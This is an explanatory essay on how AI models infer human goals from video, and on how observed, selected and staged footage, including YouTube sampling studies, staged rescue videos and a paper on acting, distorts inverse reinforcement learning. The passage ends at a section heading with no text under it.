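# What video of people who know they are watched reveals about their private goals

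## How a model infers goals from video, and where an audience enters

Video of people is a large source of training data for AI models, and some of those models learn from it what people want as well as what they do. They infer goals from behaviour. For example, someone who grinds coffee beans in the morning probably wants coffee. But most people on video knew that a camera was running, and many were performing for viewers. Their actions were aimed at both the task and other people's reactions to it, and the footage doesn't separate the two.

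A person's *private objective* is what they would pursue in a situation if nobody's reaction to their behaviour mattered. The *audience* is anyone whose reaction the person takes into account, including viewers, bystanders, a researcher, or the buyer of the footage. The private objective is what matters when a household robot cleans a kitchen that no visitor will see, though wanting a neighbour's good opinion is a real objective too.

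### From behaviour to reward

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much somebody wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from such a function and searches for behaviour that scores well, as when a program learns to play a video game by pushing up the score. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function, on the assumption that the behaviour roughly maximizes it. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who introduced the idea in 1998, explained it in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) with a domestic robot. The robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. It should conclude that the owner values coffee in the morning. (It should not start wanting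 coffee itself, a point that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take care to make.)

Psychologists use a close relative, *inverse planning*, which asks which goals, beliefs or preferences would have made the observed action a sensible choice. Both methods need a model of how wants turn into actions. People don't always take their best option, so the usual model lets them err, and lets them err less when more is at stake. This is the softmax rule:

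$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\text{utility} / \text{temperature})$$

Utility here covers what the action brings now and what it leads to later. Temperature measures how noisy the person's choices are. Near zero, the person almost always picks the best option, and at very high temperatures the choice is close to random. With two options, the odds of choosing the first over the second are exp(difference / temperature), where the difference is the first option's utility minus the second's.

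A learner then turns Bayes' rule on this. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, write the step as follows, with R for a candidate reward function:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(\text{behaviour} \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

The softmax rule gives the probability of the behaviour under each candidate. For a sequence of actions, this is the product of the probabilities of the steps. P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner assigned to candidate R before observing the behaviour.

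### What video is supposed to provide

Models use video in roughly three ways. Some learn to predict or generate frames. Given a hand reaching for a tap, such a model produces a likely next second, and so learns what people usually do without being given a goal. Others learn to imitate. Plain video contains no motor commands, so an imitating system first has to recover the actions from the images, for instance by tracking hands. A third group learns rewards, for example by scoring a frame by how near it seems to the end of the task (a progress reward). A robot can then practise until its own camera images score well. IRL belongs to this third group, but an audience affects the results of all three. If people scrub pans more on camera than off it, a frame predictor will generate too much scrubbing, an imitator will copy it, and a learned reward will favour it.

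Learning preferences this way relies on the hope that the record of human behaviour is big enough, and close enough to what people want, to serve as evidence. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) states this hope most fully. One of its principles for beneficial machines is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences, and one of its reasons for optimism is that there is so much behaviour to learn from. Cameras and keyboards capture some of it directly, and books, films and broadcasts add what Russell calls "the vast human record".

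Russell recognises that this record can mislead. In the talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he warned that books are a very biased source, mostly about kings, princes and elite white men. *Human Compatible* recommends that machines treat communications as moves in a game, because people often have reasons to be dishonest. His approach therefore already allows for an audience, at least in principle, but it still needs a way to correct for the audience's influence. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell names two main challenges: human behaviour is far from rational, and preferences change. The audience problem would remain even if people were perfectly rational and their preferences never changed.

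### A pan, with and without a camera

Suppose a person with a greasy pan can either scrub it or rinse it quickly. Alone in the kitchen, the person values scrubbing 1 unit less than rinsing, because the extra cleanliness isn't worth the effort. With the temperature set at 1, the softmax rule gives a probability of scrubbing of exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)), or about 0.37 / 1.37, so the person scrubs about 27% of the time.

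Now somebody films. Looking thorough adds 2 to the value of scrubbing, the difference becomes +1, and the person scrubs 73% of the time.

A learner that sees only the filmed evenings runs the calculation in reverse. Odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.72, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, so if the learner leaves out the audience, it infers that the person's taste for scrubbing is +1. The person's true private taste is −1.

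More footage of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses, a private taste of +1 and one of −1, and starts by giving them equal probability. It then processes ten filmed evenings with seven scrubs and three rinses. Each scrub multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by 2.72 and each rinse divides them by 2.72, which leaves them at about 55 to 1. The learner now gives the false hypothesis, +1, a probability of 98%, and another hundred similar evenings would raise it further.

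Suppose instead that the learner knows about the camera and allows for an audience effect of unknown size. The false confidence goes away, but the answer doesn't appear, because every split of the +1 fits the filmed evenings equally well:

| Private taste for scrubbing | Audience effect | Predicted scrubbing, filmed | Predicted scrubbing, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | +1 | 73% | 50% |
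| +1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| +2 | −1 | 73% | 88% |

No amount of video changes the learner's prior beliefs about how to divide the +1. A good prior, such as the assumption that few people love scrubbing pans, would help, but the learner still wouldn't have learned the division from the video.

This is a small case of a general difficulty in IRL. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of it. A reward function that gives everything the same value makes any behaviour optimal; rescaling a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is optimal; and the same behaviour can be optimal under two quite different reward functions. The softmax rule with a known temperature resolves the first two here, since an indifferent person would scrub half the time and a person who cared twice as much would scrub 88% of the time, but it doesn't resolve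 the third, which is the pan problem.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how both the naive learner and the better-informed one fail. The naive learner ignores the camera, so its model of how the person chooses is wrong, a failure called misspecification. For each of the standard behavioural models, the paper gives conditions for how far real behaviour may depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong. The better-informed learner knows about the camera but cannot divide the +1. Its problem is partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions remain compatible with everything it could see.

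Footage from both conditions separates the person's private taste from the audience's effect. The log odds of scrubbing are −1 alone and +1 on camera, so the private taste is −1 and the audience adds +2. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a related result for a class of models that includes softmax choice. If the same reward function produces behaviour in sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover it up to a constant. The pan example is analogous if the camera counts as part of the environment and the person has one fixed reward function, which assigns −1 to scrubbing and adds +2 when others can see it.

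The comparison works only if the situations are the same apart from the camera. If the person films only on evenings when the pan is badly burnt, we would mistake the effect of the burnt food for an effect of the camera. A camera might also make people more careful, which would lower the temperature. Care alone could not explain the rise in scrubbing from 27% to 73%, because someone who prefers rinsing would scrub even less if their choices were less noisy. But it would make the estimate of the +2 less precise.

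### Selection, staging and reactivity

The +2 in the example represents *reactivity*, the change in people's behaviour when they know they are being observed or recorded. Video also differs from ordinary life in two other ways, either of which can produce the same footage.

*Selection* is the filtering that determines which behaviour people record, upload and watch, and which of it ends up in a training set. If the person never notices the camera and keeps scrubbing 27% of the time, but a clip of scrubbing is 7.4 times as likely as a clip of rinsing to reach the training set, scrubbing makes up 73% of the clips. A filter that favours one action by a factor of k adds the natural logarithm of k to that action's apparent utility, which is 2 in this case. From the clips alone, a learner can't tell whether the person scrubbed more for the camera or behaved as usual and had more of the rinsing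 left out.

*Staging* means arranging an event for the camera and presenting it as if it would have happened anyway, as when somebody smears grease on a clean pan to make a cleaning video. Here the learner is wrong about what the person was choosing between. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes a related case, open acting. An observer sees someone press some buttons on a cash machine and take the money, and assumes the person is getting cash. Then the person steps back and does the whole thing again, and the observer wonders if it's a way round the withdrawal limit. When the observer notices somebody filming, they realise the person is acting in a movie. A model trained on the finished film lacks both clues, because whoever is filming is out of shot and the editor has probably cut the second take.

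Selection, reactivity and staging need different remedies. For selection, it helps to know how the videos were filtered, or to draw a sample that ignores popularity. Correcting for reactivity requires comparing the same people, or similar ones, with and without an observer. Staging usually requires evidence from outside the clip about whether the event would have happened anyway. In practice, the three problems combine. One creator can dirty the pan on purpose, scrub harder because viewers will judge, and post the best of four takes.

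### Informing an observer and impressing one

People also change their behaviour to help observers. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a surgeon who operates in front of a robot trainee. Standard IRL assumes that the surgeon works as if the robot were not there, but a surgeon who wants the robot to learn will slow down, point out mistakes to avoid and explain what to do if something goes wrong. A learner that mistakes all of this for efficient surgery will draw odd conclusions about what surgeons value.

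Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this kind of teaching as a game, and Russell's book gives an example with prices. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents, but the robot doesn't know this. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. When the robot is watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00. The robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each. That batch is worth $50.00 to her, while 90 staples would be worth $49.50, so she gains 50 cents by giving up 10 cents to inform the robot.

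The signal works because Harriet and the robot want the same outcome. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) names the robot's effect on the person's actions as the primary difference between such games and IRL. A learner that models this effect can learn more from a watched person than from an unwatched one. Viewers of a public video are in a different position because the person on screen may benefit from their believing something, whether or not it is true.

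A person can use the same gesture to teach an audience or to influence what it thinks of them. Ho and colleagues describe a cook who washes thoroughly after handling raw chicken, in full view of a beginner, to teach that raw meat must not touch other food. Another cook might wash just as long so that viewers won't think the kitchen is dirty. The first cook exaggerates a real concern about contamination, and a learner should treat the extra washing as evidence of that concern. Part of the second cook's washing serves *reputation utility*, the part of a motive that depends on what others will conclude about the person from the act, and a learner should discount that part of the washing. (Researchers modelling a television game show have given this motive a term of its own.) Many cooks on video presumably do both.

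Performance of the second kind is much older than cameras. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the sociologist Erving Goffman described ordinary social life as a kind of theatre, in which people use setting, appearance and manner to manage the impression they make. They perform before an audience in a front region, and prepare or drop the role in a back region, out of the audience's sight. If Goffman is right, switching off the camera doesn't by itself reveal the private objective, because someone who scrubs the pan while a flatmate looks on is still in the front region. Comparing that evening with a filmed one would show only the effect the camera had beyond the flatmate's.

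## A random sample of YouTube: how much online video is made for the public

In a random sample of videos from YouTube, the world's most popular video service, very little looked professional, and many uploaders didn't seem to be seeking a public. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman and the researcher Ryan McGrady, drew the sample. They had set out to study harmful speech, but YouTube didn't disclose even how many videos it held, so they sampled the site to find out. YouTube's best-known videos come from people who perform for a living, so they seem a poor guide to how often a model that learns what people want from online video must allow for the influence of viewers.

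### Guessing addresses

Most research on YouTube starts from a search, a list of known channels or a chain of recommendations, and all three tend to favour popular videos. Pew Research Center's *A Week in the Life of Popular YouTube Channels* sampled popular channels deliberately. Pew followed recommendations from channel to channel for nearly a year, kept the 43,770 channels with at least 250,000 subscribers, and collected everything those channels posted in the first week of 2019. The average video got 58,358 views within seven days. Among the English-language videos, those with words like "prank" in the title had more than five times the median views of those without. These findings describe popular YouTube well, but they don't show how much of YouTube is like that.

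The Massachusetts method needs no starting list. Every video's web address ends in an 11-character code. The first ten characters can each take 64 values and the last can take 16, so there are 64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴ possible codes, about 18.4 quintillion. The codes appear to be purely random, which means that a guess is no more likely to hit a famous video than an obscure one. A program guesses codes and keeps whatever videos it finds. The hit rate also gives an estimate of the total:

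$$\text{number of videos} \approx 2^{64} \times \frac{\text{videos found}}{\text{codes tried}}$$

In *How big is YouTube?*, Zuckerman (2023) compares sampling YouTube at random to dialling random telephone numbers. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 numbers are in use.

*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a sample of about 10,000 videos found by guessing codes. Even with a billion videos online, only one guess in 18.4 billion would succeed if each query tried a single code. YouTube's search ignores case, and with this and other shortcuts each query covered about 32,000 codes. Roughly one query in 50,000 found a video. These rounded figures imply one video per 1.6 billion codes, or about 11.5 billion videos in all. Collecting the sample still took months on a university computing cluster.

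The group then used this slow sample to check a faster method that other researchers proposed in 2011. YouTube's search apparently treats a hyphen inside a code as a break between words, so a search for five characters returns up to 20 videos whose codes begin with those characters and a hyphen. This finds only videos with a hyphen in that position, but if the codes are random, the hyphen is unrelated to a video's content. The two samples looked similar, and the faster method takes only hours.

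Estimates of the number of public videos on YouTube rose from about 10 billion at the end of 2022 to about 15 billion in mid-2024. In 2025 YouTube published a count for the first time, "over 20 billion uploaded videos". Zuckerman and McGrady report in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (2026) that they reran their scripts the next day and got 19.4 billion. The two figures are close, especially since their method misses private and deleted videos, which YouTube may have counted. The research firm Omdia put the total at 29 billion by the end of 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026*, 2026).

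Guessing video codes also works on TikTok, where half of each code is a timestamp. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected about 5 million posts, more than 99% of those from one hour in April 2024.

### Views and viewers

The median YouTube video in the 2024 sample had 41 views. About 4% of videos had none, and only about 4% had more than 10,000. In the sample behind the 2023 paper, sixteen of about 10,000 videos accounted for more than half of all views, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026), which describes the group's public dashboards, reports that a video with 150 views has been viewed more than about two thirds of the videos on the site.

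Almost all viewing goes to the most popular videos. YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views, Zuckerman notes, and recommendations drive around 70% of its traffic. Omdia found that the least-watched 99% of videos receive 9% of viewing time. Music and professionally filmed content dominate viewing time overall, according to ICT Business' *YouTube reaches 29 billion videos as music and Shorts dominate viewing*.

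A low view count doesn't show what the uploader wanted, though. A video with 41 views could be a message to a cousin or a failed attempt at fame. Somebody has to watch the videos to tell these apart, so the group coded 1,000 videos from the first sample by hand.

### What people upload

The coders had drafted questions about editing and monetization (how a video earns money), but Zuckerman and McGrady report that these were mostly irrelevant because so little of the sample was professionally produced. Such questions are more relevant to research that starts from established channels. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022), for example, used a dataset of 71 million videos from 136,091 English-language channels to study the various ways creators earn money beyond YouTube's own advertising.

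Nearly 30% of the hand-coded videos were about video games. In some, a player commented for viewers, while others had no narration or showed friends playing together with their microphones on. Religious content made up about 3%. The group also found homework assignments, school lessons, classified ads, family birthdays, selfies set to music and messages to friends. In *There are 14 billion videos on YouTube*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, McGrady recalls a condo board meeting that somebody seemed to have uploaded because one resident couldn't attend. A few uploaders appeared to be fumbling with their phones and may not have known they were uploading anything. Others were clearly copying popular creators without their audience.

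Much of this material can succeed without a large audience. An ad for a used car succeeds if one person watches it and buys the car.

Hindi videos give the clearest sign that whole communities use YouTube this way. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, drew 246,381 random videos and compared those in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. Hindi videos had a median length of 29 seconds, against 119 for English, and more than half of them were uploaded in 2023. Hindi had the largest share of videos with zero or one view (9.6%, against 7.1% for English) but the smallest share with zero or one like (44%, against 59%). If a video's few viewers know the uploader, you'd expect it to collect likes despite its low view count. When the researchers watched some of these videos, they found what looked like video postcards, with comments containing terms of endearment for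 spouses and relatives.

This is still a hypothesis. Hindi videos are far more often Shorts, YouTube's short vertical format, and another study found that Shorts attract more likes per view whoever makes them. India's 2020 ban on TikTok probably explains much of the growth and the short length. But in the group's follow-up study, Zheng and colleagues report preliminary findings that a larger proportion of Hindi content is meant for friends, family or other small audiences.

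Zuckerman and McGrady call this everyday use the *quotidian web* and argue that it is worth studying for the same reason as the sewers of Pompeii. Archaeologists learned what ordinary people there ate from food remains and from expenses scratched into walls, rather than from the frescoes and grand houses that drew visitors. They also compare it to a collection of photographs in Budapest. Customers of Hungary's state photo developer could ask for "only the good ones", and media researchers later rescued some of the rejected prints from the bins. Those prints show the insides of ordinary flats in the 1980s in detail that would be hard to match in a planned archive.

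The Budapest collection is a useful case because a filter did choose it. The technicians selected for blur and bad colour, which presumably have little to do with how somebody furnishes a bedroom, just as a hyphen has little to do with the content of a video. Selection misleads a learner when it depends on the behaviour the learner is trying to understand, and popularity plainly can. (The people in the photographs still knew about the camera, so the archive helps with selection much more than with reactivity.)

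The premise that online video is mostly performance for the public therefore seems right about what people watch but wrong about what they upload. The evidence about uploads is weaker. View counts are hard data, but the coders had to guess uploaders' intentions, often in languages they didn't understand, and they published no figure for the share of videos meant for strangers.

### How filtering restores the bias

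Whether a model is trained mostly on performance depends on which videos its builders choose. Omdia analyst Daoud Jackson describes YouTube's content as the backbone of Google's video training data for Gemini, but we can't tell from that how much weight Google gives to videos like a recorded condo meeting.

A dataset can become biased toward popular videos at the first step, when its builders look for candidates. Platforms earn money from engagement, so they have reason to make their search tools return popular results. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who searches YouTube for videos about antidepressants and might get a sample whose median view count is orders of magnitude above the platform's. Instructional datasets such as HowTo100M also began with searches. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared three ways of collecting TikTok videos on the same topics and found that the commercial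 tool Apify returned videos with more views than either mode of the official research interface. The official interface isn't a safe baseline either. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit in which over 55% of the videos from TikTok's supposedly random option had been posted on a Saturday.

Choosing videos by subject has a similar effect. *DataVista* (2026) tests whether AI models understand data videos, which explain statistics with animated charts. It isn't a training set, but it shows how much a sensible selection can differ from the platform as a whole. Its median video has about 5,349 views, and 28.5% have more than 100,000, compared with under 1% of English videos in the random sample. It also includes a cluster of recent videos with around 40 views, so a selection can differ this much without a strict popularity rule.

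An explicit minimum number of views is much harsher. The distributions that McGrady and colleagues published show how much of each language would survive:

| Views required | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 35% | 37% | 36% | 35% |
| More than 1,000 | 14% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| More than 10,000 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| More than 100,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

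Even a minimum of 100 views excludes nearly two thirds of YouTube's videos. A minimum of 10,000 also excludes a larger share of Hindi videos than of videos in the other languages. If the family-video hypothesis is right, this is partly because the people who uploaded those Hindi videos never wanted strangers to watch them.

To see what a floor does to the share of performance, suppose that people made 5% of the videos below 10,000 views for the public, and 90% of those above. Both percentages are invented. Since about 4% of videos are above the line, a uniform sample contains

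$$0.96 \times 0.05 + 0.04 \times 0.90 = 0.084$$

or 8.4% videos made for the public. A sample with a 10,000-view floor contains 90%.

The choice of sample changes what a model learns about people's tastes. In the earlier example, people scrub the pan 73% of the time for viewers and 27% of the time alone. If we assume for now that everyone who isn't filming for the public behaves as if alone, the uniform sample shows scrubbing in about 31% of clips. A learner that ignores audiences then estimates a taste of −0.8, not far from the true −1. The filtered sample shows scrubbing in 68% of clips, and the same learner estimates +0.8. The floor alone causes this change of sign, because people behave the same way in both samples.

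A view count measures a video's success, not its uploader's hopes, so the result for the uniform sample depends mostly on the invented figure of 5% for the share of low-view videos made for the public. If half of the low-view videos were failed attempts at popularity, 52% of the uniform sample would be made for the public, and random sampling would help much less. The hand-coding found little professional work, which suggests that half is too high, but amateurs can perform for strangers too. Even at 5%, low-view videos are so numerous that they include more than half of all the videos made for the public.

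Quality filters don't use view counts. *Panda 70M*, a set of captioned clips from YouTube, labels each clip as "desirable" or with a defect. In one tutorial on crimping pliers, two clips about using the tool are labeled desirable, while the closing card, white text on black, is labeled as a still foreground image. A learner loses nothing if that card is dropped. But a random sample of YouTube contains many videos that are little more than manipulated photos, and a lot of shaky, dim phone footage. Other common filters score sharpness, steadiness or how attractive a frame looks, and people who want an audience have more reason to work on all of these.

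Suppose a quality filter passes 60% of the videos made for the public and 10% of the rest (invented figures again). Applied to the uniform sample, it raises the share made for the public from 8.4% to about 35%. This effect is smaller than that of the view floor, but harder to notice, because people can set up a quality filter without thinking about popularity. Researchers could easily measure real pass rates by running a dataset's filters over a random sample and comparing the videos that pass with the full sample.

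Builders also have to decide whether to count videos or minutes. The durations that McGrady and colleagues report imply that English videos longer than 20 minutes make up 12% of uploads but well over half of the footage. A model trained on every minute learns mainly from these long videos, whatever share of uploaders made them.

### Video that shows nobody

The hand-coded videos come from a sample collected in 2022, when YouTube held about 10 billion videos. If Omdia's count of 29 billion is comparable, roughly two thirds of the videos now on YouTube are newer than the sample. Omdia names AI-generated content as one cause of the growth, alongside Shorts and the Indian market. AI-generated content is therefore a substantial part of the new material, but its share can't be estimated from a list of causes.

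The share of generated video matters because a fully generated clip of someone scrubbing a pan records no one's decision about scrubbing. The person who typed the prompt chose only what to post. A learner that treats the clip as behaviour is learning from another model's depiction of what people do, and that model may have been trained on filtered video. Popularity could then affect the evidence twice, once through the training data and again through which generated clips people decide to upload.

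Random sampling could supply the missing estimate of what share of new uploads is synthetic. If the true share were 10%, hand-coding 1,000 random uploads would give an estimate within about two percentage points of it, provided the coders could recognise generated video. That gets harder as the generators improve. The coders would also need a rule for classifying clips that combine real footage with a synthetic voice.

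### Small audiences

People who aren't filming for the public may still care who is watching, although the calculation with the pan assumed that they behave as if alone. The condo board knows that an absent resident will watch. A pupil who records homework may care far more about the opinion of the one person who grades it than about the opinion of ten thousand strangers. A preacher performs for a congregation whether or not anyone uploads the sermon. Reputation utility depends on whose opinion the person cares about, so it needn't shrink with the number of viewers. Different audiences do create different pressures, though. Someone filming for relatives has a reason to seem happy and well fed, but little reason to stage a fake animal rescue.

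The sample also has gaps. Nearly 30% of the hand-coded videos concern games, which may reveal a lot about how people like to play but very little about their other preferences, such as how they like their kitchens. The sample also leaves out private videos and unlisted ones, which don't appear in search. These probably include much of what people film with the least thought for strangers.

Using more of this material would raise a consent problem. Zuckerman and McGrady don't publish their list of videos, because many uploaders may not realise that their videos are public, or may assume that nobody will find them. The coders also saw many children who seemed to be under 13, YouTube's minimum age. Researchers who want the full samples must apply and agree not to identify anyone. A company that trained on the same videos to get a less theatrical picture of human life would be using footage of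 people who never expected a stranger to watch, and who might have behaved differently if they had.

Finally, people choose what to record and what to upload. A family might film a birthday but not the argument afterwards, and then post the take in which the candles went out. Random sampling can avoid the bias that search engines, recommendations and dataset filters introduce among uploaded videos, but it can't recover what people never filmed or uploaded.

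## Staged rescues and pranks, and a model of acting

Some uploaded videos record events that happened only because somebody wanted to film them. Fake animal rescues are a well-documented example. A creator puts a kitten in a pit with a large snake, films the attack, and then saves the kitten.

The Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition (SMACC), then a group of 29 animal protection organisations, spent six weeks collecting links to such videos on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. It found 1,022 videos with about 572 million views, according to *Spot the Scam* (2024), a summary from SMACC's parent network, Asia for Animals. About a fifth of the videos asked viewers for donations. Lady Freethinker, a member group that supplied 417 of the links, says the view total covers 605 of the videos, an average of about 945,000 views each.

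The coalition inferred the staging from signs in the videos and accounts. In one video, a puppy's head is stuck for over a minute in a bottle that somebody appears to have cut to fit. The "ticks" that creators pick off some dogs are beans or seeds stuck to the fur. In another video, a person with tweezers spends 12 minutes failing to grip what looks like a small snake in a monkey's ear.

We can't infer from these counts what share of rescue videos are fake, because the researchers went looking for fakes. The same is true of Lady Freethinker's *Animal Cruelty Goes Viral* (2026), for which four researchers searched five platforms in May and June 2026. They logged 1,657 links to animal cruelty of all kinds and classed 188 as fake rescues. A more informative figure is that platforms suggested 22% of the links in the 2024 study to the researchers without a search, although the researchers' earlier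 viewing may have prompted some of those suggestions.

People also stage scenes with other people. In one video, the Australian YouTuber Adrian Gee posed as a blind man, asked strangers to change a $5 note, and handed them a $50 note to see if they would take advantage. The video got over 2 million views. NextShark's *Prankster Admits His Biggest Viral Video Was Staged* reports that the television programme Today Tonight then found that the people he approached were paid actors, all listed on a casting website. A learner that used this video as evidence about honesty would learn only how Gee wanted strangers to appear.

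In other pranks, only the pranksters are acting. *Influencer pleads guilty to criminal impersonation for viral pranks at Arizona businesses* (Billeaud and Marcelo, 2026) describes how Heston James Cobb put on a Chipotle shirt and told the restaurant's staff that he was going to "clean house". A group of men then flooded in and ignored requests to leave, and one of them cleaned a tabletop with a mop. The staff weren't acting, and presumably they really wanted him to leave. A learner would have to take the staff's behaviour at face value but ignore the mopping, even though both are in the same video.

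The help in a "kindness" video can be real even if the meeting is less spontaneous than it looks. INSP's *The kindness influencers* describes an influencer, Weidenhofer, who approaches 88-year-old Ed Bambas at his workplace as if in passing, listens to his life story and gives him $400. The video raised $1.6 million for Bambas. In ABC News' *‘Kindness’ influencers on TikTok give money to strangers. Why is that controversial?*, a man says he thought such videos were fake until his mother appeared in one. A learner might correctly infer that the giver wants to help but still badly overestimate how often people give money to strangers when nobody is filming.

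### What creators optimize

Random sampling found that few uploads are professional, but professional creators show most clearly how pursuing viewers shapes what people do on camera. Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, runs YouTube's most-subscribed channel. His 36-page guide for new staff, *How To Succeed In MrBeast Production*, leaked in 2024. Passionfruit's *‘How to Succeed at MrBeast Production’ Handbook Leaked* dates the guide to around 2022 and reports that two former producers confirmed it is real. Business Insider also verified it with former staff, according to Rogelberg (2024) in *Youtube’s MrBeast looks for ‘obsessed’ employees*.

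The guide names three measures that matter: the share of people who click after seeing the thumbnail, the average time they watch, and the average percentage of the video they watch. Clicks affect which activities get filmed. Donaldson writes that spending 50 hours in ketchup takes about as much time and effort as spending 50 hours in his front yard, but the ketchup video is "easily 100x more viral".

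That factor is a guess, but it illustrates how large the bias could be. If a dataset sampled videos in proportion to their views, a factor of 100 would add its natural logarithm, 4.6, to the apparent appeal of sitting in ketchup. This is more than twice the effect of the camera in the greasy pan example.

Watch time affects what happens in a video. One MrBeast video lost 21 million of its 60 million viewers in the first minute, which Donaldson considers better than usual for YouTube. The guide therefore tells staff to put interesting material first and allow no dull moments. For example, a video about a man surviving for weeks in the woods should cover several days in its first three minutes. In another video, a contestant had to live in a circle in a field for 100 days, and the team brought his house in by crane about 30 seconds after the start. Donaldson admits there were far easier ways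 to hook viewers, but says no other YouTuber could have used the crane stunt. He also asks staff to think hard before spending over $10,000 on anything viewers won't see.

An observer who assumed that these people were only trying to house a man in a field would struggle to explain why there was a crane. The guide also says "We don't fake things", and a stunt that is openly a stunt isn't staging in the sense used here. The stunt is therefore evidence that people can choose what to do for the sake of an audience even when nobody pretends they would have done it anyway.

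### The robot and the cheese

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) models acting mathematically. Inverse planning means inferring someone's goals from their actions. An actor starts with the goal that viewers should infer and looks for actions that will lead them to it. Honest teachers do something similar when they exaggerate a demonstration, except that the goal they convey is their own.

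The main example is an animated kitchen with a robot, a living cube of cheese, a pink tile and a green tile. The cheese wants to reach one of the tiles, but its attempts to move succeed only 60% of the time. The robot may want to reach a tile too, and it is strong enough to push the cheese. On each turn the robot also receives the cheese's reward multiplied by ρ, which can be −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3. A positive ρ makes the robot helpful, a negative one makes it hostile, and zero makes it indifferent.

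To plan, the program computes a Q-value for every possible move. This is the total reward a character can expect if it makes that move now and plans well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The simulated viewer assumes that characters choose their moves by applying the softmax rule to these Q-values, with a temperature of 0.5.

The viewer starts with 30 equally likely hypotheses, one for each combination of the cheese's tile (two options), the robot's tile (pink, green or neither) and ρ (five values). So before anything moves, the viewer thinks there is a 40% chance that the robot is helpful. After each move, the viewer updates all 30 probabilities by Bayes' rule.

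Chandra and colleagues first animated a helpful robot by letting both characters plan in the ordinary way. The cheese got to pink by itself, and the robot, which wanted green, went to green and stayed there. The robot seemed not to care about the cheese.

The Q-values explain this. While the cheese is safe on pink, its reward is the same whichever route the robot takes to green. Being helpful therefore adds the same amount to the Q-value of each of those moves, and the softmax rule depends only on differences between Q-values. A helpful robot and an indifferent one walk to green with the same probability, so the walk can't tell the viewer which one it is. (It does count against hostility, since a hostile robot would have reason to go and push the cheese off its tile.)

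For the staged version, the program searches for a script σ that maximizes the viewer's belief in helpfulness, added up over T moments:

$$f_{\text{help}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\rho > 0 \mid \text{everything shown up to } t)$$

With 15 moments, the highest possible score is 15. A script scores close to that only if the robot looks helpful early and continues to. The formula doesn't include the robot's actual goals, and the program never has to choose any.

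A script consists of a starting position and a sequence of moves with their outcomes. The program draws 500 random starting positions and builds a script from each by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring step. It can also set whether the cheese's attempts to move succeed. In the resulting animation, the cheese heads for pink, and the robot pushes it there and then steps back.

Two further terms keep the scripts believable. One rewards scripts in which both characters seem rational, and the other penalises scripts in which the cheese's success rate is far from 60%. Without them, the optimizer might produce a script in which the cheese fails ten times in a row, and viewers would dismiss the scene as contrived.

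### What viewers concluded

The researchers showed 98 people a mixture of animations, 20 for each relationship and method, and asked whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or whether this was unclear. The table gives the average share of viewers who chose the intended answer:

| Intended relationship | Ordinary planning | Optimized for viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 6% | 73% |
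| Hindering | 29% | 62% |
| Indifference | 75% | 73% |

In their introduction, Chandra and colleagues say that viewers of the optimized animations were nine times more likely to identify the relationship correctly. The averages suggest that the advantage depends heavily on the relationship. It is about twelvefold for helping and twofold for hindering, and there is no significant difference for indifference.

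I-don't-care behaviour is easy to show because the characters in ordinary animations often don't interact at all. This also makes the result for helping harder to interpret, because the ordinary planner started from random situations, in which the robot often had nothing useful to do, while the optimizer could pick a start in which the cheese needed a push. The 73% therefore reflects the choice of starting scene as well as the choice of movements.

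A second experiment separates the two better, because the scene stays the same. A hopping lamp-like figure pulls a box up a hill. The researchers trained one controller for a light box and another for a box five times as heavy. They then adjusted the movements for the light box until a simulated viewer was as confident as possible that the box was heavy, so that the figure seemed to struggle. When 35 people compared pairs of animations, 95.7% judged the light box pulled with the adjusted movements heavier than an identical box pulled normally, and 68.6% judged it heavier than the box that really was heavy.

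### Why staging makes a learner overconfident

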